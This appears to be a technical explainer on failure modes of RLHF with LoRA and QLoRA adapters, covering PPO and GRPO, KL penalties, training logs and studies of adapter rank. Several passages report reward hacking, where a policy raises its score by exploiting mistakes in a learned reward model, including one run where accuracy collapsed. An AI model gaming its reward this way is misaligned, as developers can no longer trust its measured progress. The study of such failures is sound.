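# Failure modes of RLHF with LoRA and QLoRA adapters

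## How reinforcement learning with low-rank adapters works and what its logs show

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce responses that people prefer. Engineers start with a model that can already follow instructions, have it respond to a batch of prompts, score the responses, and adjust the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. They repeat this many times. RLHF needs a lot of memory because the hardware has to hold the model's weights, the optimiser's running statistics for every weight being trained, and often several other models of about the same size.

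Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the memory needed for training by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added matrices, called the adapter. QLoRA also stores the frozen weights in 4 bits each instead of 16. These methods let people with one or two graphics cards do RLHF, and many runs outside the largest laboratories use one or the other.

Reinforcement learning runs with low-rank adapters often go wrong. The reward may stop rising, or the model may drift far from where it started, give responses that are all alike, or score well without answering well. Full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, has the same problems, so it isn't obvious how much the adapter contributes to them.

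### One training step

The model being trained is called the policy because what matters is the probability it gives to each possible response. *Using LLaMA models with TRL*, from Hugging Face, describes the full process of training a policy with adapters using TRL, the company's open-source library for this kind of training. Before reinforcement learning begins, the process includes supervised fine-tuning on question-and-answer text and training a model to score responses.

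The loop then repeats four steps. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts. A scorer gives each response a numerical reward. The training code converts rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse a response did than expected. Last, the optimiser changes the trainable weights so that tokens with positive advantages become more likely and tokens with negative advantages become less likely.

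Asking people to rate every fresh batch would be slow and expensive, so RLHF normally uses a learned reward. The engineers collect human comparisons in advance and train a reward model to imitate them. In the Hugging Face recipe the comparisons come from Stack Exchange, where users' votes show which of two answers they preferred, and the loss for each pair is

−log σ(reward of preferred answer − reward of rejected answer),

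where σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the model scores the preferred answer further above the other. The recipe uses 100,000 pairs for training and 50,000 for testing, and the reward model is itself a LoRA adapter, of rank 8.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the response and assigns the reward. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the usual definition for mathematics, a reward of 1 if the final answer is equivalent to the known one and 0 otherwise. The checker needs no training and has no learned preferences to exploit, but its signal is coarse, and it works only for tasks where a program can check the response.

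Training against a checker isn't strictly RLHF, because it uses no human preferences. Much of the recent evidence about adapters comes from training with such verifiable rewards, and those findings may not carry over to training with a reward model that scores some responses wrongly.

### Advantages, PPO and GRPO

A reward of 0.7 can be good for a hard prompt or poor for an easy one, so it has to be compared with the reward expected for that prompt. The two common algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate this expected reward.

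Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the value model, to predict from a partly written response how much reward is still to come. The advantage of a token depends on the gap between those predictions and what actually happened. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) notes that the value model is typically about as large as the policy and is hard to train, because its predictions have to be accurate at every token but the reward usually arrives only at the last one.

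Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which that paper introduced, drops the value model. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose the policy generates eight answers to a problem (the default group size in TRL) and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so every token of a right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and every token of a wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the reward part of the update.

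The update itself is nearly the same in both algorithms. Write ρ for the probability that the current policy gives a token, divided by the probability that the policy gave it when it generated the response. Both algorithms maximise the average over tokens of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A ),

with ε commonly 0.2. When the advantage is positive, raising ρ pays off until it reaches 1.2, after which the expression goes flat and that token stops pushing. When the advantage is negative the same thing happens at 0.8. The clip keeps the optimiser from squeezing too much out of one batch. It does nothing if the optimiser makes only one update per batch, because ρ is then exactly 1, at least so long as the software that generates the text and the software that trains on it agree about the probabilities.

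The original GRPO experiment fully fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model, with 64 responses per question and one update per batch. It used a learned reward model, even though the subject was mathematics. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH benchmark.

### The KL penalty

Left to maximise a reward model's score, a policy can wander into text that no longer resembles what the reward model saw in training. The standard restraint is a penalty on distance from a reference policy, a frozen model that is usually the supervised checkpoint. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this as the most popular form of regularisation in RLHF as of 2026. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

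KL = average of [ log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) ],

where π is the policy, π_ref the reference, x a prompt and y a response that the policy has sampled. The policy then trains on a penalised reward, r − β·KL, in which β sets the strength of the restraint. Because the average runs over the policy's own samples, the penalty is heavy where the policy puts probability on text that the reference finds unlikely, and light where the policy has merely abandoned something the reference would have written.

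PPO subtracts the KL penalty from the reward at each token. TRL's PPO code sets the penalty coefficient, β, to 0.05 by default. If the log-probabilities of the tokens in a 50-token response are on average 0.1 higher under the policy than under the reference model, the penalty lowers the response's score by 50 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.25.

GRPO puts the KL term directly in the loss rather than in the reward. It estimates the KL term for each token as q − log q − 1, where q is the reference's probability for the token divided by the policy's. This estimate is never negative. For a token with probability 0.25 under the policy and 0.5 under the reference, it is +0.31, while the plain log difference is −0.69. The two estimates agree on average over many samples from the policy.

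*DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation now gives a default of zero, which removes the KL penalty, because training worked without it in several studies of reasoning models. That default may well suit runs with a verifiable reward, but anyone who uses the same code with a learned reward model gets a setting chosen for a different problem.

### What the adapter adds

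Everything so far applies equally to full fine-tuning. LoRA changes only which numbers the optimiser can move. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing each chosen weight matrix W and computing with

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

instead. If W has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k, with the rank r much smaller than either dimension. However long training lasts, the change to W can never have a rank above r.

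A rank-r adapter for an m by n matrix has (m + n)r trainable parameters (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026, *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*). A 4096 by 4096 matrix, a common size in mid-sized models, has 16,777,216 weights. Its rank-16 adapter has (4096 + 4096) × 16 = 131,072 parameters, 1/128 as many.

Training starts with random values in A and zeros in B, so the product BA is zero and the adapter initially has no effect on the model's output. The first update changes only B, because the gradient for A has B as a factor and is therefore zero. Later updates change both matrices.

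The factor α/r scales the adapter's contribution relative to that of the frozen weights. Hugging Face's *PEFT Integration* guide (PEFT is parameter-efficient fine-tuning) lists defaults of rank 16 and alpha 32, which double the adapter's raw contribution. With the Adam optimiser, changing alpha has roughly the same effect as changing the learning rate, according to Hu and colleagues, who kept alpha fixed. Adapters also use a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, about ten times higher in the Hugging Face guide.

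Most of the memory saving comes from the optimiser. Hugging Face estimates that a 7-billion-parameter model needs 2 bytes per parameter for 16-bit weights and 8 more for Adam's statistics, which comes to 70 GB before any intermediate results. With LoRA and an 8-bit base model, the rule of thumb is 1.2 to 1.4 GB per billion parameters, or under 10 GB for the same model.

### Four-bit storage

*QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) compressed the frozen weights further. Its software splits each matrix into blocks of 64 weights, divides each block by its largest absolute value to scale it to the range from −1 to 1, and replaces every weight with the nearest of 16 fixed levels, which can be encoded in 4 bits. The paper introduced a format called 4-bit NormalFloat (NF4), whose levels follow the quantiles of a normal distribution. Trained weights tend to have that distribution, so each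 level covers about the same number of weights.

Each block of 64 weights must also store its scale. A 32-bit scale adds half a bit per weight, so QLoRA quantises the scales too, which reduces the overhead to 0.127 bits per weight. The 4096 by 4096 matrix shrinks from about 34 MB to under 9 MB.

Whenever a layer runs, the software expands its 4-bit weights to 16-bit numbers before multiplying, then adds the adapter's 16-bit contribution. Gradients flow back through the expanded weights to the adapter matrices A and B, but the stored weights never change. Dettmers and colleagues report that QLoRA reduces the memory needed to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model from more than 780 GB to less than 48 GB.

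"QLoRA: Efficient Finetuning of Quantized LLMs" reports that, for a 7-billion-parameter model, the 4-bit base takes 5,048 MB of memory and the adapter takes 26 MB. Choosing a tiny rank therefore saves almost no memory.

Expanding the weights does not undo the rounding, so the adapter's base model differs slightly from the 16-bit original. This difference matters when other software generates text from the 16-bit version.

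### A reference model for free

Computing the KL penalty requires the reference policy's probability for every sampled token. In full fine-tuning, this means keeping a second copy of the model in memory, which takes 14 GB for 7 billion parameters at 16 bits. Training with an adapter doesn't require a second copy, because turning the adapter off gives the model as it was before reinforcement learning began.

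PyTorch's *disable_adapter* sets a "disabled" flag on every module that has an adapter, returns control to the caller, and clears the flag afterwards. The trainer runs the sampled text through the model once with the adapter on and once with it off, then compares the probabilities. This requires an extra pass through the model.

Full fine-tuning with PPO and a learned reward requires four models: a policy, a reference, a value model and a reward model. GRPO removes the value model, the adapter removes the need for a separate reference, and a verifiable reward removes the reward model. Together, these changes leave one set of large weights. For runs that need a reward model, Hugging Face's *Multi Adapter RL (MARL)* describes adding it as another adapter on the same base model, but warns that the developers had not tested whether such training converges.

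Since B starts at zero, the policy and reference are identical before the first update, and the KL between them should be zero. The first logged KL is therefore an easy check on the setup.

The trick assumes that the base model without an adapter is the intended reference. The Hugging Face recipe ensures this by merging the adapter from supervised fine-tuning into the weights before reinforcement learning starts. Without the merge, a run can measure its drift from the wrong model.

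### Reading the logs

A training library logs dozens of numbers at each step. Six of them carry most of the information about a run's health.

| Quantity | What it measures | Healthy run |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Average score of the sampled responses, with or without the KL penalty | Rises unevenly, then levels off |
| Reference KL | Average log-probability gap between policy and reference | Starts at zero and grows slowly |
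| Entropy | Spread of the policy's next-token probabilities | Declines gradually, stays well above zero |
| Response length | Tokens per response, and the share that hit the length limit | Changes gradually, with few responses cut off |
| Clip fraction | Share of tokens whose ratio ρ has left the band around 1 | Small, or zero with one update per batch |
| Gradient norm | Overall size of the gradient on the trainable weights | Above zero, without repeated spikes |

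Only some entries in the right-hand column are based on explicit guidance. According to Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation, the penalised reward should keep rising if training works, and the average ratio ρ should stay around 1.0. A value of 2, 1000 or 0.1 means that successive policies differ too much. The other entries follow from the definitions and ordinary practice, and none of them is a threshold.

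The same documentation includes an example that uses full fine-tuning and a learned reward. After a 1-billion-parameter model was trained with PPO on summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4o mini, acting as judge, preferred its output 64.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% for the supervised checkpoint. An outside judge is useful because the reward can rise either when the responses improve or when the policy exploits a weakness in the reward model.

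Several of these numbers are easy to misread.

- TRL's PPO code logs two KL values. One compares the policy with the reference. The other, under the name "approxkl", compares consecutive policies and can stay tiny while the policy travels a long way in small steps. RLinf's *Training Metrics*, from another training library, likewise uses "approx_kl" for the gap between old and new policies.
- TRL's GRPO code logs the reference KL only when β is above zero. At the default setting the curve is simply missing, and a run can drift unobserved.
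- One of the two PPO entropy measures adds up negative log-probabilities over the whole response, so longer responses push it up even if the policy is no less certain about each token.
- With an adapter, the gradient norm covers only A and B. Comparing it with the norm from a full fine-tuning run makes little sense.

The loss is the logged value most likely to mislead newcomers. In a forum thread, *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, a user worried that nothing was happening. Someone replied that the final KL, 0.00055, times the KL coefficient β, 0.04, is 0.000022, almost exactly the reported loss. With one update per batch, every probability ratio ρ equals 1 and the advantages within a group cancel, so only the KL term remains. The gradient does not cancel, because raising the probability of a good response changes the weights differently from lowering that of a bad one. The user's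 gradient norm stayed between about 0.06 and 0.12, which showed that the model was training. TRL now averages over tokens, so long responses count for more and the cancellation is no longer exact, but the loss is still a poor guide to progress.

For GRPO, a seventh number is useful, the fraction of samples in groups where every response received the same reward. Hugging Face logs it as "frac_reward_zero_std". When it approaches 1, nearly every prompt is too easy or too hard, and the policy has almost nothing to learn from, however many responses it generates.

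### What the original papers tested

Neither of the papers that introduced LoRA and QLoRA contains a reinforcement learning experiment.

Hu and colleagues describe their method as "agnostic to training objective", which is true of the formula, but their experiments all used supervised training. They tested RoBERTa and DeBERTa on language understanding, GPT-2 on generating text from structured data, and GPT-3 on database queries, sentence inference and conversation summaries. The adapters performed well on these tasks. On WikiSQL, the database task, GPT-3 scored 73.8% with full fine-tuning and 74.0% with an adapter of 37.7 million parameters. With adapters on two of the attention matrices, it scored 73.4% at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64, a difference well within the noise. Hu and colleagues also caution that a small rank won't work for every task, such as adapting a model to a language absent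 from its original training.

Dettmers and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models and said they avoided reinforcement learning so that differences in training objective would not confuse their comparisons. Two of their datasets, OASST1 and HH-RLHF, contain human rankings of alternative responses, the kind of data RLHF uses. They trained only on the top-ranked responses, treating them as ordinary supervised examples. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, 4-bit models with adapters averaged 53.1%, compared with 53.0% for 16-bit ones. To match the 16-bit results, they had to put adapters on every linear layer, whereas Hu and colleagues had adapted only the attention weights. Even for supervised training, they did not establish that QLoRA matches full fine-tuning at 33 and 65 billion parameters.

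The QLoRA paper compares its own supervised model with another group's RLHF model, which doesn't show how QLoRA behaves inside an RLHF loop. The paper's 33-billion-parameter model, Guanaco, reached 97.8% of ChatGPT's score on a chatbot test, while Open Assistant, a model of the same size trained with RLHF on the same dataset, reached 94.9%. The margins of error are above four points each way. Dettmers and colleagues left the trade-off between supervised training and RLHF to later work.

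That omission matters because in reinforcement learning the policy generates its own training data instead of learning from a fixed dataset, so an error in one update changes the next batch, and the errors can compound. The clipped ratio and the KL penalty also use the exact probability of every token, while a multiple-choice score depends only on which answer ranks highest. A rounding error too small to change any answer can still shift the ratio and the penalty. Neither paper could show whether a rank that is sufficient for imitating examples is also sufficient for optimizing a reward, or whether restricting the update to a low-rank change keeps the policy near its reference.

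## The view that a well-configured adapter learns like full fine-tuning

In *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025), John Schulman, lead author of the original PPO paper, concluded that even an adapter of rank 1, the lowest possible, can match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning if a few settings are right. If he is correct, most failures of adapter runs come either from wrong settings or from problems that would also have occurred with full fine-tuning.

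### Counting the bits

A supervised example gives the model a target at every token. In a policy-gradient method such as PPO or GRPO, the policy generates a whole response, perhaps thousands of tokens long, and receives one reward. Schulman argues that this reward carries about one bit of information, and that a very small adapter can store all the information a run provides.

Let R be the reward function, which the policy doesn't know at the outset. The gradient from one response is

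G = S × Adv,

where Adv is the advantage and S is the gradient of the response's log-probability. S depends only on the policy and on the tokens it happened to sample, so it reveals nothing new about R. Whatever G reveals about R has to come in through the advantage. Multiplying the advantage by a very long vector can't add information (the general rule is the data processing inequality), so

I(G; R | history) ≤ H(Adv).

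The left side is the number of bits of information the gradient contains about R, given the training so far. The right side is the entropy of the advantage. If a checker only marks responses right or wrong, this entropy is at most about one bit per response, even though the gradient may have billions of coordinates.

Schulman's MATH experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 responses to each, so at one bit per response, training supplied at most 10,000 × 32 = 320,000 bits of information. A rank-1 adapter on every weight matrix of Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters. Earlier research estimated that neural networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, so the adapter can hold about 6 million bits, nearly 19 times the information supplied by training. Schulman makes the same calculation for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained on 5.3 million responses, and predicts that a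 low-rank adapter could reproduce the result.

The figure of 320,000 bits is a high estimate. A problem that the policy always or never solves supplies no bits, and one that it solves a quarter of the time supplies 0.81 bits per response. The blog post *sft v rl* (2025) derives a tighter bound in a toy model where the only unknown is the correct answer to each problem. In that model, K responses to one problem carry at most log₂(K + 1) bits in total, because either one of the K answers is right or none is. For 32 responses that is about 5 bits instead of 32, which reduces the total for the MATH run to roughly 50,000.

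Storage is therefore not the problem, but a bit count can't show whether a rank-1 matrix can represent the required weight update or how fast an adapter learns. For example, a single bit can choose between two full-rank updates, neither of which a rank-1 adapter can represent exactly. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize* (2026) measured storage by training models on random tokens. Full fine-tuning stored 3.95 bits per parameter. Adapters took a long time to fill, and their measured storage after 16,000 steps was 14 to 34% lower than after much longer training. Many reinforcement learning runs stop after a few hundred steps.

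*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that describes itself as speculative, suggests that so few bits can improve a model so much because they all concern success at the task. Most of the information in supervised text concerns choices of wording that don't affect success. On this account, a few bits suffice only when the base model is already close to being able to do the task.

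### The experiments

Schulman's reinforcement learning experiments all compared adapters with full fine-tuning on mathematics problems with verifiable rewards. For GSM8K and MATH, he used the Llama-3.1-8B base model. He avoided Qwen models there because their pretraining included data that improves their mathematics, which makes it harder to isolate what they learn from reinforcement learning. The algorithm resembled GRPO, except that it subtracted the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation.

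Schulman searched over learning rates separately for each rank and for full fine-tuning, which makes this comparison better designed than most in this area. A shared learning rate would have put one method at a disadvantage. At their best rates, even rank-1 adapters matched the peak reward of full fine-tuning, within the considerable noise of such runs. They also did well over a wider range of rates than full fine-tuning did.

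A larger experiment used Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepMath, a set of about 103,000 generally harder problems, with responses limited to 8,192 tokens. The learning curves for the different ranks and for full fine-tuning were almost identical, as were the scores on problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a difficult American school competition. Both methods produced policies that wrote longer responses, checked their work and went back over mistakes.

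The experiments were probably sensitive enough to detect a shortage of capacity, since Thinking Machines Lab did detect one in supervised training. Low-rank adapters fell behind full fine-tuning after a certain number of steps, and the higher the rank, the later this happened. The lab saw no such pattern under reinforcement learning.

However, the experiments compare only reward, accuracy and response length. Two policies can earn the same reward with very different entropy or at very different distances from the reference policy, so matching reward curves don't show that the runs were equally healthy. The matching curves also come from the best learning rate in each sweep, and someone who trains once, at a rate copied from elsewhere, can't be sure of using the best one.

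### The settings that matter

Schulman's first condition concerns where the adapters go. Hu and colleagues had adapted only the attention matrices, and many people copied them. Schulman found that attention-only adapters lag behind adapters on the feed-forward (MLP) layers, which hold most of a model's parameters, both in supervised training and in reinforcement learning on MATH. Extra rank doesn't close the gap. In a supervised comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, attention-only adapters of rank 256 (0.25 billion parameters) did worse than MLP-only adapters of rank 128 (0.24 billion). Adding attention adapters to MLP adapters brought no gain, but the usual advice is to adapt every layer, which adds little overhead.

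The second condition is a learning rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning. The ratio appeared in both the supervised and the reinforcement learning sweeps, and a formula fitted to supervised runs on 14 Llama and Qwen models gave 9.8. Nobody has a good explanation for it. The obvious derivation gives a ratio of the model's hidden size divided by 2α, or 64 for a hidden size of 4096 and an α of 32. Schulman observed the factor of ten in two model families, and it is a sensible place to start a learning rate search.

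For short runs, of under 100 steps or so, he suggests a factor of about 15, on what he calls anecdotal evidence. The reason lies in how B grows. One optimiser step changes the product BA by

ΔB·A + B·ΔA + ΔB·ΔA.

At the start B is zero, so the second term vanishes and changes to A barely affect the model's output. As B grows, the same change to A moves the output further. The effective learning rate therefore rises during the run even if the nominal rate is constant.

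In a layer with 4096 inputs, the entries of A start at a scale of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. Adam moves each entry by about the learning rate at each step, so at a rate of 0.0001, an entry of B needs about 160 steps in the same direction to reach that scale. Real gradients change direction, so it will usually need more. A 50-step run ends while B is still small, and a higher learning rate compensates for this. A rate that looked good in a 50-step trial may therefore be too high several hundred steps into the real run.

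The condition on batch size has less evidence behind it. On 10,000 supervised examples, adapters lost more performance than full fine-tuning as batches grew, and a higher rank didn't help. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the work in TRL, therefore recommends keeping the effective batch below 32. But in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured an average accuracy of 43.0% with batches of 32 and 42.5% with batches of 128, a difference too small to support a rule.

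### Replications

Hugging Face trained SmolLM3-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, for 500 steps on mathematics problems with a verifiable reward. A rank-1 adapter on all linear layers, at a learning rate of 0.00001, produced the same training-reward curve as full fine-tuning at a tenth of that rate. This tests the recipe more than the theory, since Hugging Face's guide shows one pair of learning rates and no accuracy on new problems.

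mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* did sweep the learning rate. It compared adapters of ranks 1, 16 and 256 with full fine-tuning on Qwen3-1.7B, again with a verifiable mathematics reward, and rank 1 kept up. The runs lasted only 50 steps of 256 responses each, with responses limited to 1,024 tokens, so they can't rule out a gap that opens later. In separate supervised runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, the best rate for a rank-256 adapter was exactly ten times that for full fine-tuning, while the best rate for rank 1 was only about five times as high.

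The most thorough replication is a student's 2026 Stanford course report, *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density*. Gernitis trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH using LoRA adapters of five ranks and full fine-tuning, with three random seeds for each. Under a verifiable reward, the rank-1 adapter scored 55.0% on held-out problems and full fine-tuning scored 55.3%, up from 37.5% before training. The test set had only 100 problems, so differences of less than about five points mean little.

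Gernitis also tested whether a reward that carries more information needs a higher rank, as the bit count implies if capacity is what matters. He tried a learned reward for every reasoning step, and then a signal for every token that measured agreement with a larger teacher model. Rank 1 matched full fine-tuning in both cases, and he concludes that the capacity argument is false. That conclusion seems too strong, because the runs were too short to show why rank 1 was enough. Each run produced only 1,600 responses. Even with a hundred scored steps per response, that makes 160,000 scores, which a rank-1 adapter should hold easily if Schulman's figures are right.

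### Slower learning at ranks 1 and 4

The blogger kalomaze got less clear-cut results in *RL Learning with LoRA*, using the open-source training library prime-rl. The experiments compared ranks 1, 4, 16 and 64 on three tasks with verifiable rewards. The first task was sorting names alphabetically over several turns. Rank 1 was enough to learn it, though full fine-tuning stayed slightly ahead. The second task was to reorder the shuffled steps of a procedure, with a reward only for a perfect answer. Ranks 1 and 4 learned clearly more slowly than ranks 16 and 64 over 100 training steps. The gaps between ranks were wider still on the third task, long mathematical reasoning with a 7-billion-parameter model.

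kalomaze doesn't take this as a refutation. Even the rank-1 curve was still rising when the unscrambling run ended, and kalomaze suspects that low ranks may simply need longer to arrive at the same place. That would still matter to anyone paying for the computing time, but it is a milder claim than that small adapters can't learn the task.

Another possible explanation comes from two claims about the scaling factor α/r that can't both be true for the same optimiser. Schulman holds that the factor makes early learning independent of rank. kalomaze writes that it makes high-rank adapters learn more slowly, and so used rsLoRA, a variant that scales the adapter by α/√r, to compare ranks.

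The disagreement comes from measuring different things. kalomaze measured gradient norms. At the first step only B changes, and its gradient is s times the gradient at the layer's output times the vector Ax, where s is the factor in front of BA and x is the layer's input. Ax has r entries, so the gradient norm grows as s√r. If s is α/r, a rank-64 adapter has one eighth of the gradient norm of a rank-1 adapter. If s is α/√r, the norms are equal. kalomaze's logs show both patterns.

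But Adam divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of that entry's size, so each entry of B moves by about the learning rate η whether the gradient is large or small. The layer's output then changes by the sum of r contributions, each proportional to sη. With s = α/r, the rank cancels out.

| Factor s | Gradient norm of B | First change in output, plain gradient descent | First change in output, Adam |
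|---|---|---|---|
| α/r | falls as 1/√r | falls as 1/r | same at every rank |
| α/√r | same at every rank | same at every rank | grows as √r |

kalomaze's reasoning would hold for plain gradient descent. For Adam, the usual choice, Schulman is right. His early learning curves for different ranks lay so close together that he worried a bug was making the code ignore the rank.

Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, analysed an optimiser that uses only the sign of each gradient entry, a simplified stand-in for Adam. They proved that, when A starts random and B starts at zero, a scaling factor proportional to 1/r makes the best learning rate independent of rank. With a constant factor, the best rate falls as 1/√r. They then ran GRPO on Llama-3.1-8B with GSM8K problems and a verifiable reward, and under 1/r scaling the best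 rate was nearly the same across ranks. Reinforcement learning was also more sensitive to the learning rate than supervised training. Too low a rate only slowed supervised training, while in reinforcement learning a rate too far off in either direction substantially lowered the final reward.

If the prime-rl comparison used Adam with the same learning rate at every rank, scaling by α/√r made the rank-64 adapter's first update about eight times as large as the rank-1 adapter's. By the formula of Chen and colleagues, the best learning rate under that scaling falls as r^(−1/4), so it should be almost three times lower at rank 64 than at rank 1. If the shared rate was on the low side, the small adapters would have learned slowly because of it, whatever their capacity. A learning-rate sweep at each rank would show whether the rate or the capacity limited them.

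### A stronger dissent

Yin and colleagues conclude more firmly that training with verifiable rewards needs some minimum number of trainable parameters. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on mathematics problems for 1,024 steps. Across six benchmarks, full fine-tuning averaged 44.9%, while LoRA adapters averaged 42.5% at rank 32, 43.9% at rank 16 and 40.5% at rank 1. DoRA, which splits each weight matrix into a size and a direction and applies the low-rank update only to the direction, had the highest average, 46.6%. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) reports that DoRA's updates spread over more independent directions than LoRA's at the same nominal rank.

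Every method used the same learning rate, 0.00001, so these figures shouldn't be read as measurements of capacity. By Schulman's rule, a rate that suits full fine-tuning is about ten times too low for an adapter, and the other rates that Yin and colleagues list for adapters are all even lower. The rank-1 adapter averaged 40.5%, the same as the untrained model, and a plain mean of the six benchmark scores puts even the rank-32 adapter level with the untrained model. An adapter that had run out of capacity should have learned something first. It seems more likely that the adapters' weights hadn't changed enough, and that reward stalled because the learning rate was carried over from full fine-tuning.

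DoRA's advantage also nearly vanished in a 7-billion-parameter model, where it averaged 55.0% against 54.8% for ordinary LoRA. But nobody has rerun the 1.5-billion-parameter comparison with a proper sweep, so there may still be a real gap at rank 1.

### Thirteen parameters

If rank 1 has far more room than reinforcement learning needs, it should be possible to go lower. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, did so with a method they call TinyLoRA. It finds the few strongest directions of each frozen weight matrix (two, in the main experiments) and trains only how to recombine them:

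W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V come from the singular value decomposition of W, and the matrices P are random and fixed. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ. Different layers can share them, so the whole model can have as few as one trainable parameter.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K with GRPO and a verifiable reward, choosing the best of seven learning rates at each adapter size and averaging over three seeds. With 13 parameters (26 bytes), accuracy rose from 76% to 91%. With 120 parameters, it reached 95%. Supervised training at the same two sizes reached only 83% and 84%. We'd expect this gap from the information argument, since supervised training has to fit every token of the worked solutions, including wording that doesn't matter.

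It is less clear that the policy learned to reason in 26 bytes. Before any training, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K in the evaluation that Morris and colleagues used for their harder MATH experiments, so much of the jump from 76% may come from learning how to lay out an answer. They suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training changed its style, perhaps by encouraging longer responses.

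In the harder experiments, the results depended heavily on the starting model. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, training 196 parameters recovered 87% of the average gain from full fine-tuning. For Qwen2.5-7B-Math, which started with a lower average and had more room to improve, 196 parameters recovered only 29%, and about 100,000 recovered 80%. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining. Still, 100,000 parameters is about a thirtieth of the size of a rank-1 adapter on an 8-billion-parameter model. The results support the claim that ordinary adapters are big enough for this kind of mathematics, and Morris and colleagues are careful not to extend it to other subjects.

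### Learned rewards

A learned reward model gives scores like 1.37 instead of marking responses right or wrong. The one-bit bound no longer applies, but the same inequality still limits each response to log₂ B bits if the advantage can take B distinguishable values. With 256 values, the limit is 8 bits per response, so the MATH run of 320,000 responses would supply at most 2.56 million bits. Even if all 16 bits of a 16-bit score carried information, the total would be 5.12 million, which still fits in the 6 million bits of a rank-1 adapter.

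PPO changes this only slightly. Its value model gives each token a separate advantage, but the value predictions depend only on earlier training, so the final score is still the only new information about the reward. The KL penalty adds none, because it compares two models that the trainer already has. A reward model that scores every token could provide more, because the bound in *sft v rl* then grows with the length of the response.

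The arithmetic still applies, but it is no longer reassuring, because R now stands for the reward model and not for what people want. The information that reaches the adapter includes the reward model's mistakes as well as its good judgements, and an adapter with spare capacity can store both. Schulman's view therefore gives no reason to expect a low rank to prevent reward hacking. In Gernitis's experiments, for example, the step-by-step reward came from a learned model that never saw the correct answers, and accuracy first rose and then collapsed to about zero at every rank and in full fine-tuning.

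Few studies directly compare LoRA with full fine-tuning under learned rewards. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), from Google and Google DeepMind, used LoRA for both the reward model and the policy on six datasets, including summarisation and helpful or harmless responses. The results were comparable to those of RLHF with full fine-tuning, and the reinforcement learning stage used up to 27% less memory. This is the best evidence that the view holds for RLHF itself, and it predates Schulman's article by more than a year.

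*Judging the Judges* (2026) reports evidence against this view. It compared three rewards from language models that graded responses against written criteria. As the judging improved, the final score rose from 0.296 to 0.317 and then 0.330 with full fine-tuning, but it was 0.295 under all three rewards with a rank-32 adapter on all attention and MLP layers. The paper suggests that the adapter had run out of capacity. The bit counts above make that hard to believe at rank 32, and an adapter that learned too slowly for the fixed amount of compute would give the same flat result. A higher rank should help if the adapter lacked capacity, and a higher learning rate should help if it learned too slowly.

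## The view that low rank keeps the policy close to its starting point

An adapter might make reinforcement learning safer as well as less resource-intensive. If limiting each weight change to a few directions keeps the policy near the reference model, a run with an adapter should need a weaker KL penalty, or none, and the model should keep more of its earlier abilities.

LoRA's mathematics doesn't guarantee that the policy stays close to its starting point. Rank limits how many independent directions a change can have, but not the size of the change. Multiplying BA by a thousand, for example, leaves its rank the same. Small changes can also have large effects, as when Morris and colleagues raised GSM8K accuracy by 15 points with 13 parameters. If low rank does restrain the policy, it must be because of how training moves the adapter, and only experiments can provide evidence of that.

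### PPO without the penalty

Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, trained LLaMA 7B with PPO and a reward model based on human preferences. They put rank-8 adapters on the attention matrices only, and needed two A100 GPUs instead of the eight needed for full fine-tuning. A pool of language models compared the policy's answers to 805 instructions with those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003. A separate test checked each factual claim in biographies that the policy wrote of 183 people.

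| Model | Win rate | Claims that were correct | Tokens per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised checkpoint | 37.0% | 39.7% | 121 |
| PPO, full fine-tuning, KL penalty | 46.7% | 34.5% | 248 |
| PPO, adapter, KL penalty | 47.5% | 39.4% | 171 |
| PPO, adapter, no penalty | 48.2% | 38.4% | 218 |

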